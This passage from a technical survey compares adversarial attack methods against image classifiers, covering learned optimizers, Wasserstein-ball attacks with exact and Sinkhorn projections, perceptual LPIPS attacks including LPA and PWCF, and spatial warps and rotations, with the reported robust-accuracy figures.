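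The time allowed per image can greatly change the result. One adversarially trained model with obfuscated gradients kept 63.56% accuracy against A³ under the normal time limit, but only 17.70% when each attack could take 30 seconds per image. The longer search took about 26 hours and the final attack another 38.

### Do learned attacks work on new kinds of defense?

A learned rule might fit the defenses in its training set and fail on new kinds. MAMA showed no sign of overfitting to the four models it was trained on. Its gain over ODI alone averaged about 0.12 points on those models and about the same on the eight others. But all 12 models were adversarially trained, the only kind Yang and colleagues chose to study, so the results don't show whether the gain would carry over to detectors, randomized models or models with masked gradients.

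Judging by their formulas, these optimizers are likely to have trouble with masked gradients. In Xiong and Hsieh's rule, if the gradient rounds to zero, the memory stays at zero and the image never moves. When gradients are very small, tanh(u) is close to u, so a gradient 1,000 times smaller gives a step about 1,000 times smaller, whereas a sign step would keep the same length. MAMA's LSTM also takes the size of the gradient as input, so a model that rescales its logits could give it inputs unlike any in its training. MAMA's updates are pulled toward the PGD direction only during training, so that wouldn't correct the problem.

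A search that starts over for each defense avoids the transfer problem, but it can only combine ideas it was given. Yao and colleagues tested A³ on defenses that experts had already broken by hand. NES was known to reduce one defense to 0.16% accuracy. With NES removed from the search, A³ found another attack that left 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack. On a defense with a detector, an expert's attack left 0% and A³ left 3.07%. On the detector in the table above, the best handcrafted attack left 31.6%, while A³ left 39.54% with a sequence of three attacks and 26.87% with eight.

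## Attacks within a Wasserstein ball

Both PGD and the learned optimizers enforce an L-infinity limit by clipping. Clipping can't enforce a limit on Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves within an image and how far. That limit requires a different projection, and an attack with a poor one can miss most of a model's errors. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) replaced an attack that used an approximate projection with one that used an exact projection. The measured accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network fell from 65.6% to 3.4%.

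### The distance and the ball

Treat the brightness of each pixel as mass. A transport plan Π lists how much mass moves from each pixel i to each pixel j, and C_ij is the cost of moving one unit between them, usually the distance in pixels. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

W(x, z) = min Σ Π_ij·C_ij, where Σⱼ Π_ij = xᵢ, Σᵢ Π_ij = zⱼ and no Π_ij is negative.

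The two images must have the same total mass. In a color image, the attacks move mass only within each color channel. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every image whose distance from x is at most δ, which is ε times the total mass of x. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move 10% of the mass by one pixel or 5% by two.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed this perturbation set because small shifts, rotations and distortions barely change what a person sees but can change pixel values a lot. The table compares three changes to a 32 by 32 image with an average pixel value of 0.5.

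| Change | Largest change to a pixel value | Wasserstein radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole image by one pixel | up to 1 | 1.0 |
| Add a checkerboard of +8/255 and −8/255 | 8/255 | 0.03 |
| Brighten the left half by 8/255 and darken the right half by 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.50 |

The last two changes are the same size under any Lp norm, but the half-and-half change needs 16 times the Wasserstein radius because its mass must move 16 pixels on average instead of one.

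The radii in published attacks on CIFAR-10 are often far too small for a whole-image shift. Wu and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.005. Any mass that moves travels at least one pixel, so at most δ can move, and the absolute pixel changes sum to at most 2δ. For the image in the table, ε = 0.005 gives a sum of at most 15.4, not much more than the L1 limit of 12 mentioned earlier. At these radii the ball behaves like a small L1 ball with the added constraint that mass can only move between nearby pixels.

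### Why projection is hard

Even checking whether an image lies in the ball requires solving a linear program for the optimal transport plan, with one unknown for every pair of pixels. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is 614,656 unknowns. A full plan for an ImageNet image has billions. Projecting an image w onto the ball also requires finding the new image z, by minimizing ½‖w − z‖² over z and the plan Π together. PGD has to solve this problem at every step.

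### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the projection affordable by changing the problem slightly. They scaled images to a total mass of 1 and solved

minimize ½‖w − z‖² + γ Σ Π_ij log Π_ij

under the same constraints on Π. The added term is the negative entropy of the plan, which is lower when the plan spreads mass more evenly. The method of Lagrange multipliers then gives a dual problem with one variable αᵢ for each source pixel, one variable βⱼ for each destination and a single variable ψ for the budget. At the solution,

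Π_ij = exp(αᵢ)·exp(−ψC_ij − 1)·exp(βⱼ) and zⱼ = wⱼ − γβⱼ.

The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, updates one group of variables at a time:

1. Set each αᵢ so that the mass leaving pixel i adds up to xᵢ.
2. Set each βⱼ so that the mass arriving at pixel j equals wⱼ − γβⱼ. Because βⱼ appears both inside and outside an exponential, the solution uses the Lambert function, the inverse of t·eᵗ.
3. Take a Newton step on ψ, which raises ψ if the plan costs more than the budget and lowers it if the plan costs less. Keep ψ at zero or above.
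4. Repeat until the values settle, then return z.

The first two updates closely resemble the Sinkhorn iteration, an older method that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a matrix.

Each update still involves every pair of pixels, so Wong and colleagues let mass move only within a 5 by 5 window around its starting pixel. This cuts the transport plan for an MNIST image from 614,656 entries to at most 19,600. It also prevents mass from moving more than two pixels horizontally or vertically, whatever the radius. Other window sizes gave similar results, except that a 3 by 3 window was weaker.

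On CIFAR-10, a projection took 30 to 40 rounds of updates, each taking about 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100 images. The attack ran for up to 400 PGD steps, increasing ε until it succeeded, so a full run took about four to five minutes per batch.

### The 2019 results

The attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 25% of images at ε = 0.01 and reduced its accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at ε = 0.1. It needed much larger radii against an undefended MNIST network, with a success rate of 50% at ε = 0.5 and 94% at ε = 1.

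Two kinds of training appeared to help. A CIFAR-10 network with certified robustness to L-infinity changes of 2/255 fell from 66% accuracy to 61% at ε = 0.1. A network adversarially trained with the Wasserstein attack kept 76%, compared with 80.7% on clean images. The 61% and 76% figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and later work showed that the attack used to measure them was weak.

### What the entropy term did to the attack

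Wu and colleagues tested the projection on its own. They drew two random 400-pixel images at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball around the other. With a radius of 0.5, the result should lie on the boundary, but projected Sinkhorn returned images at distances of 0.267 to 0.437. Smaller values of γ gave distances closer to 0.5, but the method failed numerically when they reduced γ further. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

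The entropy term favors spreading mass even where the image does not need to change. In an image with 100 equally bright pixels, each has mass 0.01. If the gradient step moves ten of them onto ten empty pixels and the projection undoes the move, ½‖w − z‖² rises by only 0.001. With the 2019 setting γ = 1/1000, spreading every pixel's mass over 25 positions can lower the entropy term by up to ln(25)/1000, or 0.0032. The solver therefore uses much of its budget on moves that cancel out between neighbors.

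When PGD takes small steps, each projection moves the adversarial example back toward the clean image, so the attack makes almost no progress. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn attack's adversarial examples were on average only 0.11 from the originals, although the budget was 0.5.

Wong and colleagues noticed that Wasserstein perturbations trace the shapes in an image and took this to be a property of the distance. Wu and colleagues could reproduce the effect with their attack only by making the entropy term large. With a small term, the perturbations were sparse and moved just a few pixels.

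### One price for the whole image

Wu and colleagues optimized the plan instead of the image. Once the plan is known, the adversarial image follows by adding up the mass that arrives at each pixel. The problem becomes

max L(Σᵢ Π_ij) over plans with Σⱼ Π_ij = xᵢ and Σ Π_ij·C_ij ≤ δ.

The derivative of the loss with respect to Π_ij is gⱼ, the gradient at the destination, because the loss depends only on where mass ends up.

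A Frank-Wolfe attack on this problem needs an LMO that finds the allowed plan with the largest Σ Π_ij·gⱼ. Only the budget links one pixel's choice to another's. For any allowed plan and any number ψ ≥ 0,

Σ Π_ij·gⱼ ≤ Σ Π_ij·gⱼ + ψ(δ − Σ Π_ij·C_ij) = ψδ + Σ Π_ij(gⱼ − ψC_ij) ≤ ψδ + Σᵢ xᵢ·maxⱼ(gⱼ − ψC_ij).

The first inequality holds because the plan stays within budget. The last holds because no way of moving pixel i's mass gives a higher value than sending all of it to the destination with the highest gⱼ − ψC_ij, where ψ acts as a penalty per unit of distance. By linear programming duality, the lowest value of the right-hand side over all penalties equals the best value any allowed plan can reach. An optimizer can therefore search over the single number ψ instead of a huge plan, choosing each pixel's destination separately at each value of ψ.

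Suppose three pixels in a row have masses x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the transport cost equals distance, the budget is 0.1, and the loss gradient is g = (0, 1, 3). Before any mass moves, Σ xⱼgⱼ is 0.9.

| Price ψ | Best choices | Cost of the moves | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pixels 1 and 2 send everything to pixel 3 | 1.3 | 1.80 |
| 1.75 | Pixel 2 sends everything to pixel 3 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| 2 | Pixel 2 gains equally by staying or moving to pixel 3 | 0 to 0.3 | 1.10 |
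| 3 | Nothing moves | 0 | 1.20 |

The bound is lowest at ψ = 2. The budget then determines how much of pixel 2's mass moves to pixel 3, which is 0.1, or a third of it. The new image is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and the linearized loss rises by 0.2 to 1.1. Comparing the moves directly confirms this choice, since moving mass from pixel 2 to pixel 3 gains 2 per unit of budget, compared with 1.5 from pixel 1 to pixel 3 and 1 from pixel 1 to pixel 2.

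Because of the tie at the best ψ, a rounding error that puts ψ slightly below 2 sends all of pixel 2's mass to pixel 3, which uses three times the budget. Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small entropy term to the LMO, so that the share of pixel i's mass sent to pixel j is proportional to exp((gⱼ − ψC_ij)/γ). In the example, γ = 0.001 gives ψ = 2.0007, and pixel 2 sends one third of its mass. With γ = 1, the same budget would gain only 0.149, because some mass would move in directions that help less or do harm.

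The exact projection uses the same idea. After a gradient step, PGD has a table G that is no longer an allowed plan, and it needs the nearest plan that is. For a given price ψ, the solver handles each source pixel separately:

1. Subtract ψC_ij from every entry in the pixel's row of G.
2. Subtract one further constant from the whole row and set negative entries to zero, choosing the constant so that the row adds up to xᵢ.

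The penalty on transport cost is too low if the resulting plan's transport cost exceeds δ, and may be too high if the cost is below δ. Wu and colleagues start from a proven upper limit on the penalty and halve the interval of possible values each time. About 15 halvings determine the penalty to within 0.0001. They first tried Dykstra's algorithm, a standard method that alternates between the two constraints, but found it too slow.

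### How far accuracy fell

Wu and colleagues compared their two attacks with projected Sinkhorn, run with several values of γ, on undefended networks. All the attacks used 5 by 5 windows. The figures are accuracy under attack. The ImageNet results come from 100 images, 72 of which the network labels correctly without an attack.

| Dataset and ε | Sinkhorn, larger γ | Sinkhorn, smallest γ that ran | PGD, exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
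|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0% | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 52.4% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the exact attack reduced accuracy to about 3% at one twentieth of the radius that Wong and colleagues needed. Their Sinkhorn attack had an advantage in this comparison because its images could exceed the valid pixel range. Wu and colleagues corrected their images with a final projection that also limits how much mass each pixel can receive. Without that step, PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 to 42.6% instead of 63.4%, but its images could be invalid. In a separate check at ε = 0.5, uncorrected PGD produced a pixel more than four times as bright as white.

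Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy slightly less than PGD in nearly every comparison. But it ran faster and worked without tuning its step schedule, while PGD needed a search over four step sizes.

On CIFAR-10 with the smaller γ, Sinkhorn took 79 rounds per projection and the exact projection took 15. Each round of the exact projection was also 5 to 7 times as fast, so a whole projection was about 26 to 37 times as fast. On ImageNet, a round of the exact projection was only about twice as fast as a Sinkhorn round on one graphics card and slightly slower on another. A round of the LMO took a third to half as long as a round of the exact projection.

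### The step was weak too

The approximate projection does not explain the whole gap. The Sinkhorn attack also takes sign steps, which change every pixel, while Wu and colleagues' PGD keeps the relative sizes of the gradient entries. A sign step is probably a poor direction in a ball that resembles a small L1 ball.

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) changed the attack's steps and kept a Sinkhorn projection. At a radius of about 0.13, the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained kept 94% accuracy under the original attack. Larger steps lowered its accuracy to 88%, and larger steps along the gradient itself lowered it to 39%. Wu and colleagues' exact attack lowered the same network's accuracy to 1.1% at the smaller radius of 0.1. If the two papers measure the radius the same way on grayscale images, as their definitions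 suggest, both the step and the projection mattered a good deal.

Hu and colleagues also found two errors in the 2019 setup:

- **Brightness.** The 2019 definition rescales both images to a total mass of 1, so dimming an image doesn't change its distance from the original. Dividing the pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network mislabel 86% of test images at a distance of zero. Hu and colleagues require the total mass to stay the same.
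- **Clipping.** Clipping pixels to their valid range after the projection can push an image out of the ball. The weak 2019 attack rarely came close enough to the boundary for this to matter. With stronger steps, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues put the pixel limit inside the projection instead.

An evaluator can catch both errors by computing the exact distance of each finished image with a linear programming solver and checking the image's total mass and pixel range.

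### Robust models under the stronger attacks

Adversarial training with projected Sinkhorn gave very different results on the two datasets. The table shows the accuracy Wu and colleagues measured under Sinkhorn with the larger γ and under PGD with the exact projection.

| Network | ε | Sinkhorn | PGD, exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.1 | 96.5% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, trained with Sinkhorn | 0.1 | 95.0% | 1.1% |
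| MNIST, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 0.1 | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 0.005 | 85.7% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Sinkhorn | 0.005 | 81.5% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 0.005 | 81.8% | 56.8% |

On MNIST, training against the weak attack left the network far less robust than an undefended one. On CIFAR-10, it made the network somewhat robust, but less so than reported.

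Frank-Wolfe can also make a network look more robust than it is. On the Sinkhorn-trained MNIST network, accuracy under Frank-Wolfe rose from 4.8% at ε = 0.1 to 39.6% at ε = 0.5, although a larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one. The final pixel-range correction was undoing successful attacks, since accuracy at ε = 0.5 fell to 0.0% without it. PGD with the same correction reduced accuracy to 0.6%.

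### Wasserstein distance as an L1 norm

If distance between pixels is measured in city blocks (rows plus columns), any long move can be split into moves between neighboring pixels without changing the total distance. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, therefore describe a perturbation by the net flow of mass between each pair of neighbors. An MNIST image has 1,512 such flows. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the smallest L1 norm (sum of absolute values) of any set of flows that turns one into the other.

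The three-pixel example has two flows, from pixel 1 to 2 and from pixel 2 to 3, with loss gradients of 1 and 2. An L1 attack puts the whole budget on the flow with the larger gradient and reaches the same answer.

In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) based a PGD attack on these flows and report that it takes much less computation than earlier Wasserstein attacks. City-block distance is never shorter than straight-line distance, so images within a city-block budget are also within the usual straight-line budget of the same size. The attack still has to ensure that no pixel sends out more mass than it has.

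Flows also made possible the first certified defense for a Wasserstein ball, in which Levine and Feizi averaged a classifier's predictions over random noise added to the flows. Many other certificates work from the range of values each pixel can take. Wong and colleagues had pointed out that this fails for a Wasserstein ball, because even a small one lets any single pixel reach its minimum or maximum.

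### Use since 2020

New attacks from 2025 and 2026 that search the Wasserstein ball around a single image are hard to find. Korotkova and Katrutsa's Frank-Wolfe comparison from December 2025 covers only L1, L2 and L-infinity limits, where the linear minimization oracle (LMO) has a closed-form solution. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied Wasserstein PGD to time series and found that a smoothing defense had limited success.

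In recent papers with similar titles, the ball is usually around a whole dataset. Each point is an image, and the distance is how far images move on average. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives a PGD attack for this ball that rescales all perturbations in the test set by one shared factor. With an average limit of 4/255, one image can move by 8/255 if another stays still, so the resulting accuracy can't be compared with accuracy under a limit on each image. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) and *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) also use a ball around a dataset. The solution in the last paper, like the LMO, has one multiplier for each constraint and a separate choice for each data point.

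The attack in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) changes one pixel at a time to maximize the image distance from the original.

Support is mixed for the original argument that the Wasserstein ball covers natural changes such as shifts and blur. Hu and colleagues tested whether adversarial training with their Wasserstein attack protects against such changes. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under a mild blur from 35.1% to 69.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 84.4% and on images shifted by a fifth of their width from 93.6% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than an ordinary one on every rotation and blur they tried.

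## Attacks under perceptual, spatial and other general constraints

Projecting onto a Wasserstein ball takes many iterations, but a solver can compute the projection to any precision. There is no formula for projecting onto a perceptual constraint, which limits how different two images look as measured by a neural network, and the choice of approximate projection can change a model's measured accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Attacks under perceptual constraints use penalties, local approximations or a general solver for constrained problems. When the attacker may only rotate and shift the image, trying hundreds of combinations works better than following gradients.

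### Measuring how different two images look

The usual measure is learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which compares the features that a trained classifier computes from the two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built attacks on this version of it:

1. Run an image through the classifier and record the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of channel values to length 1.
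3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, and join all the layers into one long list φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists, d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The features can come from the model under attack or from a separate classifier. If they come from the model under attack, the same distance limit allows different changes for each model, so Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, for their main evaluations. They also showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across attacks, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the average AlexNet distance.

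The perturbation set contains every image whose features lie within ε of φ(x). Those features lie in a ball, but the images can form a nonconvex set. For example, a ReLU network can compute the single feature min(a, b) of two pixel values a and b as a − max(0, a − b). If φ is this feature, the clean image is (0, 0) and ε is 0.1, the set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), whose feature is 0.5 away from the clean image's. A Frank-Wolfe step toward an allowed point could therefore leave the set. The midpoint also has two nearest points in the set, (0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5), so its projection is not unique.

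### Linearizing the distance

Perceptual PGD (PPGD), the first of Laidlaw and colleagues' two attacks, takes a step and then projects, as PGD does. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of φ at the current image and g the gradient of the margin loss. A small step δ changes the features by about Jδ, so the best step of perceptual length η solves

max g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η.

By the method of Lagrange multipliers, JᵀJδ must be a multiple of g, so the step δ points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. It moves furthest in the directions that change the features least. For g = (1, 1) and J = diag(1, 10), this step raises the linearized loss by about 1.0η, while a step along g of the same perceptual length raises it by only about 0.2η.

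J is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method. Each iteration takes a forward and a backward pass through the LPIPS network. With the projection included, one PPGD step needs about ten backward passes, compared with one for PGD.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximate projections. Bisection searches the straight line back to the clean image for a point at distance ε. Newton's method moves the image against the gradient of the distance until it is within ε, usually in two or three steps. In the two-pixel example, starting from (0.5, 0.4), bisection returns (0.125, 0.1), which shrinks both changes by three quarters. Newton's method returns about (0.5, 0.09), which keeps the full first change.

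PPGD's linear approximation holds only for small steps, so a step can land far outside the allowed set, and the projection may then undo most of the progress. If the projection stops too early, the image stays outside the set and doesn't count as a valid adversarial example.

### Penalizing the distance

The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) drops the projection until the end and maximizes

L(x′) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

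where the second term costs nothing inside the set. The attack runs in five rounds. It starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by 10 whenever a round ends outside the set. Within a round, the perceptual length of the steps shrinks from ε to ε/10. If the last round still ends outside, LPA projects the image.

The rounds with a small λ can be useless. If the loss rises by 20 for each unit of distance near the boundary, no λ below 20 can keep the attack inside, so the first four rounds all end outside and only the fifth, with λ = 100, searches the allowed set. The final projection can also restore the correct label. The published algorithm returns its last image, so it can lose an adversarial example that it reached earlier.

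Fast-LPA, a faster variant, runs a single round in which λ rises from 1 to 10, with no projection at the end. Laidlaw and colleagues designed it for adversarial training and say it can't be used for evaluation because its images may lie outside the allowed set.

They compared the projections on a ResNet-50 they trained on Fast-LPA examples from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are robust accuracy, at a distance limit of 0.5 for AlexNet features and 0.25 for the model's own features.

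| Attack | Features from | Bisection | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| PPGD | The model itself | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| LPA | The model itself | 39.6% | 53.8% |

With AlexNet features, LPA beat PPGD by 26 to 41 points on the same loss and perturbation set, whereas optimizers under L-infinity limits usually differ by only a point or two. Neither projection was better in every case, so an evaluator should run both.

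People also noticed LPA's changes more often. At the AlexNet limit of 0.5, they called 27% of its images different from the original, compared with 9% for PPGD and 4.1% for pairs of identical images. LPA probably uses more of the allowed distance.

### Giving the problem to a general solver

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, passed the whole constrained problem to PyGRANSO, an existing solver that requires the loss and constraints to be differentiable only almost everywhere. They call this method PyGRANSO with constraint folding (PWCF). Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, improved PWCF and tested it more widely.

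PyGRANSO minimizes, so the objective f is the negative of the attack loss. Each constraint takes the form cᵢ ≤ 0, for example d(x, x′) − ε ≤ 0. An iteration has five steps:

1. Find the direction s that minimizes μ∇f·s + Σ max(0, cᵢ + ∇cᵢ·s) + ½sᵀHs. Here μ weights the loss against the constraints, and H approximates the curvature of the combined objective.
2. If that direction would remove too little of the current violation, lower μ and solve again.
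3. Search along s for a step length that improves μf + Σ max(0, cᵢ).
4. Update H from the change in the gradient, as quasi-Newton methods do.
5. Stop if the stopping test passes.

LPA adjusts the balance between loss and constraint at most once per round and only by factors of ten, whereas PyGRANSO can adjust it at every iteration.

**Folding.** A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with a lower and an upper bound, which makes 6,144 constraints. An L-infinity limit adds another 6,144. The problem in step 1 gets harder with each constraint, so PWCF combines a group of constraints into one by taking the Euclidean length of their violations. If one pixel value is 0.03 below its range, another is 0.04 above and the rest are valid, the folded violation is 0.05. The folded violation is zero only when every original constraint holds. Folding creates a kink at zero, which PyGRANSO can handle.

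**Clipping the loss.** An unbounded loss such as cross-entropy can outweigh the constraints and keep the search from satisfying them. PWCF caps the margin loss at 0.01, since any positive value means the input is misclassified. It caps cross-entropy at the logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for CIFAR-10), because any higher value also guarantees misclassification.

A small gradient is not a reliable stopping test when the optimum lies at a kink, because the gradient needn't shrink as the search approaches it. For example, the function |t| has slope −1 on one side of its minimum and +1 on the other, but the two slopes average to zero. PyGRANSO therefore looks for a weighted average of recent gradients that is close to zero after scaling by the estimated curvature. It stops when the size of this average and the total constraint violation both fall below their tolerances, or when it runs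 out of iterations.

The test serves a similar purpose to the Frank-Wolfe gap and works for nonconvex sets. Unlike a fixed iteration count, it can show that a run had not finished. Even if a run passes, the loss may be higher elsewhere in the set.

Liang and colleagues set both tolerances to 0.01, which is loose for an L-infinity limit of 0.03 because a single pixel value could exceed the limit by a third. An evaluator should clip the finished image to the exact limits and run the model on it again.

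### How PWCF did on the perceptual limit

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested four attacks on a network that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained on perceptual attacks. They used the whole ImageNet-100 validation set and limited perceptual distance, measured with AlexNet, to 0.5. In the table, an attack succeeds only if the resulting image fools the model and stays within the limit.

| Attack | Cross-entropy: outside the set | Cross-entropy: success | Margin loss: outside the set | Margin loss: success |
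|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.54% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| PPGD | 5.44% | 25.5% | 0.00% | 38.5% |
| LPA | 0.00% | 80.5% | 0.00% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | 0.62% | 93.6% | 0.00% | 100% |

PWCF was the best attack with either loss. It beat LPA by 13 points with cross-entropy but by only 3 with the margin loss, which LPA normally uses. PWCF may also have used more computation, since it tries ten random starts for 40 iterations each and then runs the best one for up to 400 more, while LPA's published settings allow about 200 steps. A longer LPA run might close the 3-point gap.

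The 38.5% error rate for PPGD looks too low. Laidlaw and colleagues reported 31.1% accuracy under PPGD, or errors on about 69% of images, for what appears to be the same network and limit. Their 98.4% error rate for LPA is close to the 97.0% here. The bisection projection, or a different way of counting images that the model already mislabels, could explain the PPGD gap.

The limit of 0.5 also makes this an easy test. When Liang and colleagues used PWCF to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, it found one well below 0.5 for all 85 images they checked. Every image in the test probably has an adversarial example within the limit, so the comparison exposes weak attacks but hardly separates strong ones. A smaller limit would be more informative.

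### PWCF on L1, L2, L-infinity and other norms

Liang and colleagues say they did not design PWCF to beat the best existing attacks on the standard norms, and their results are consistent with this. The next table gives the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks under each attack, run with both cross-entropy and the margin loss.

| Dataset and limit | APGD | PWCF | APGD and PWCF together |
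|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 at 12 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 at 0.5 | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity at 0.03 | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, L2 at 4.7 | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, L-infinity at 0.016 | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

Adding PWCF to APGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, and PWCF took about ten times as long as APGD. Running more APGD restarts for that extra time might find the same errors, but the table doesn't include this comparison.

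PWCF's effectiveness depends heavily on the loss. With cross-entropy under the CIFAR-10 L-infinity limit, it left the network with 88.71% accuracy, barely below the 90.81% on clean images. Its settings also matter. On the same network with the margin loss, the 2022 version of PWCF left 72.8% accuracy and the 2023 version left 68.20%.

It found smaller L1 perturbations than FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that also looks for the smallest perturbation. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, its L1 perturbations averaged 12.02, compared with 13.92 for FAB. The two attacks were nearly equal for L2 and L-infinity.

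Liang and colleagues also tried L1.5 and L8 limits. They knew of no other method to compare with, so they tested PWCF against its own results. For each of 60 CIFAR-10 images, they took the smallest perturbation PWCF had found and reran PWCF with the limit set to 0.8 and 1.2 times that perturbation's size. If the search were perfect, no attack would succeed at 0.8 and every attack would succeed at 1.2.

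| Norm | Accuracy at 0.8 times the smallest size (ideal 100%) | Accuracy at 1.2 times (ideal 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| L1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| L8 | 93.33% | 1% |

At the larger L1.5 limit, PWCF failed on about eight images for which it had already found an adversarial example within that limit. For L8, it succeeded on four images at the smaller limit, so the perturbations it first found for those images were at least 25% larger than necessary.

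The reported success rate in the 2022 test of these norms on ImageNet-100 was 100%, but the limits for the robust network were equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 40/255. Frank-Wolfe is also a natural alternative here, since it has a closed-form step for every p above 1.

### Warping the image

A warp moves pixels instead of changing their values directly. The stAdv attack, from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), gives each pixel a small displacement (Δu, Δv). The pixel at (u, v) in the new image takes its value from position (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original, computed as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, with closer pixels weighted more. For a CIFAR-10 image, stAdv searches over 2,048 displacement values instead of 3,072 pixel values.

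A tiny warp can exceed an L-infinity limit. Shifting a pixel at the edge between a black and a white region by a quarter of a pixel changes its value by 0.25, or about 64/255, while the same shift in a region of uniform color changes nothing.

StAdv sets no limit. It minimizes

L_adv + 0.05·Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²),

summed over neighboring pixels p and q. L_adv is a margin loss for a chosen wrong class that stops falling once the model returns that class. From then on, the optimizer can only smooth the warp. The second term penalizes differences between neighboring displacements and not the displacements themselves, so shifting the whole image costs nothing.

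Xiao and colleagues solved this with L-BFGS. The attack succeeded on at least 99.95% of attempts against each of three MNIST networks, and on 99.56% and 98.84% of attempts against two CIFAR-10 networks. All five networks were undefended and the attack had no size limit, so these success rates are weak evidence about the choice of optimizer.

A later attack in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces the smoothness penalty with an Lp limit on the displacements, which makes projection possible again. *SSTA* (2023) warps only a masked region and optimizes the displacements with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

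The perturbation set affects robust accuracy much more than these differences do. Laidlaw and colleagues measured 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity perturbations, and 4.8% for the same network under stAdv. Their LPA succeeded on nearly every ImageNet-100 image on which stAdv or an L2 attack succeeded, but perceptual training doesn't protect against every attack either. Liang and colleagues reduced Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptually trained network to 0% accuracy using an L1 version of APGD, with a limit equal to an average change of about 2/255 per pixel value.

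### Rotations and translations

An attacker who can only rotate and shift an image has three numbers to choose: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They compared three searches:

- **First-order search** ran 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers, from a random start.
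- **Grid search** tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all.
- **Worst-of-k** drew k random combinations and kept the one on which the model did worst.

Grid search was much stronger than first-order search, whereas first-order search is usually stronger under Lp limits. Grid search cut the accuracy of ordinary networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

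Engstrom and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradient search over rotations and shifts to the shape of the loss. As the angle and shift vary, the loss has many separate peaks of different heights, and the search stops at the nearest one. Under Lp limits, by contrast, the peaks that PGD reaches have similar heights. The number of dimensions probably matters as well. With thousands of free values, some direction usually still leads uphill, but with only three, the search can get stuck on a low peak.

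Exhaustive search is also feasible when there are few dimensions. The grid takes 775 forward passes, about twice as many passes as one 200-step gradient run. Trying just two settings for each of 3,072 pixel values would take 2^3,072 passes.

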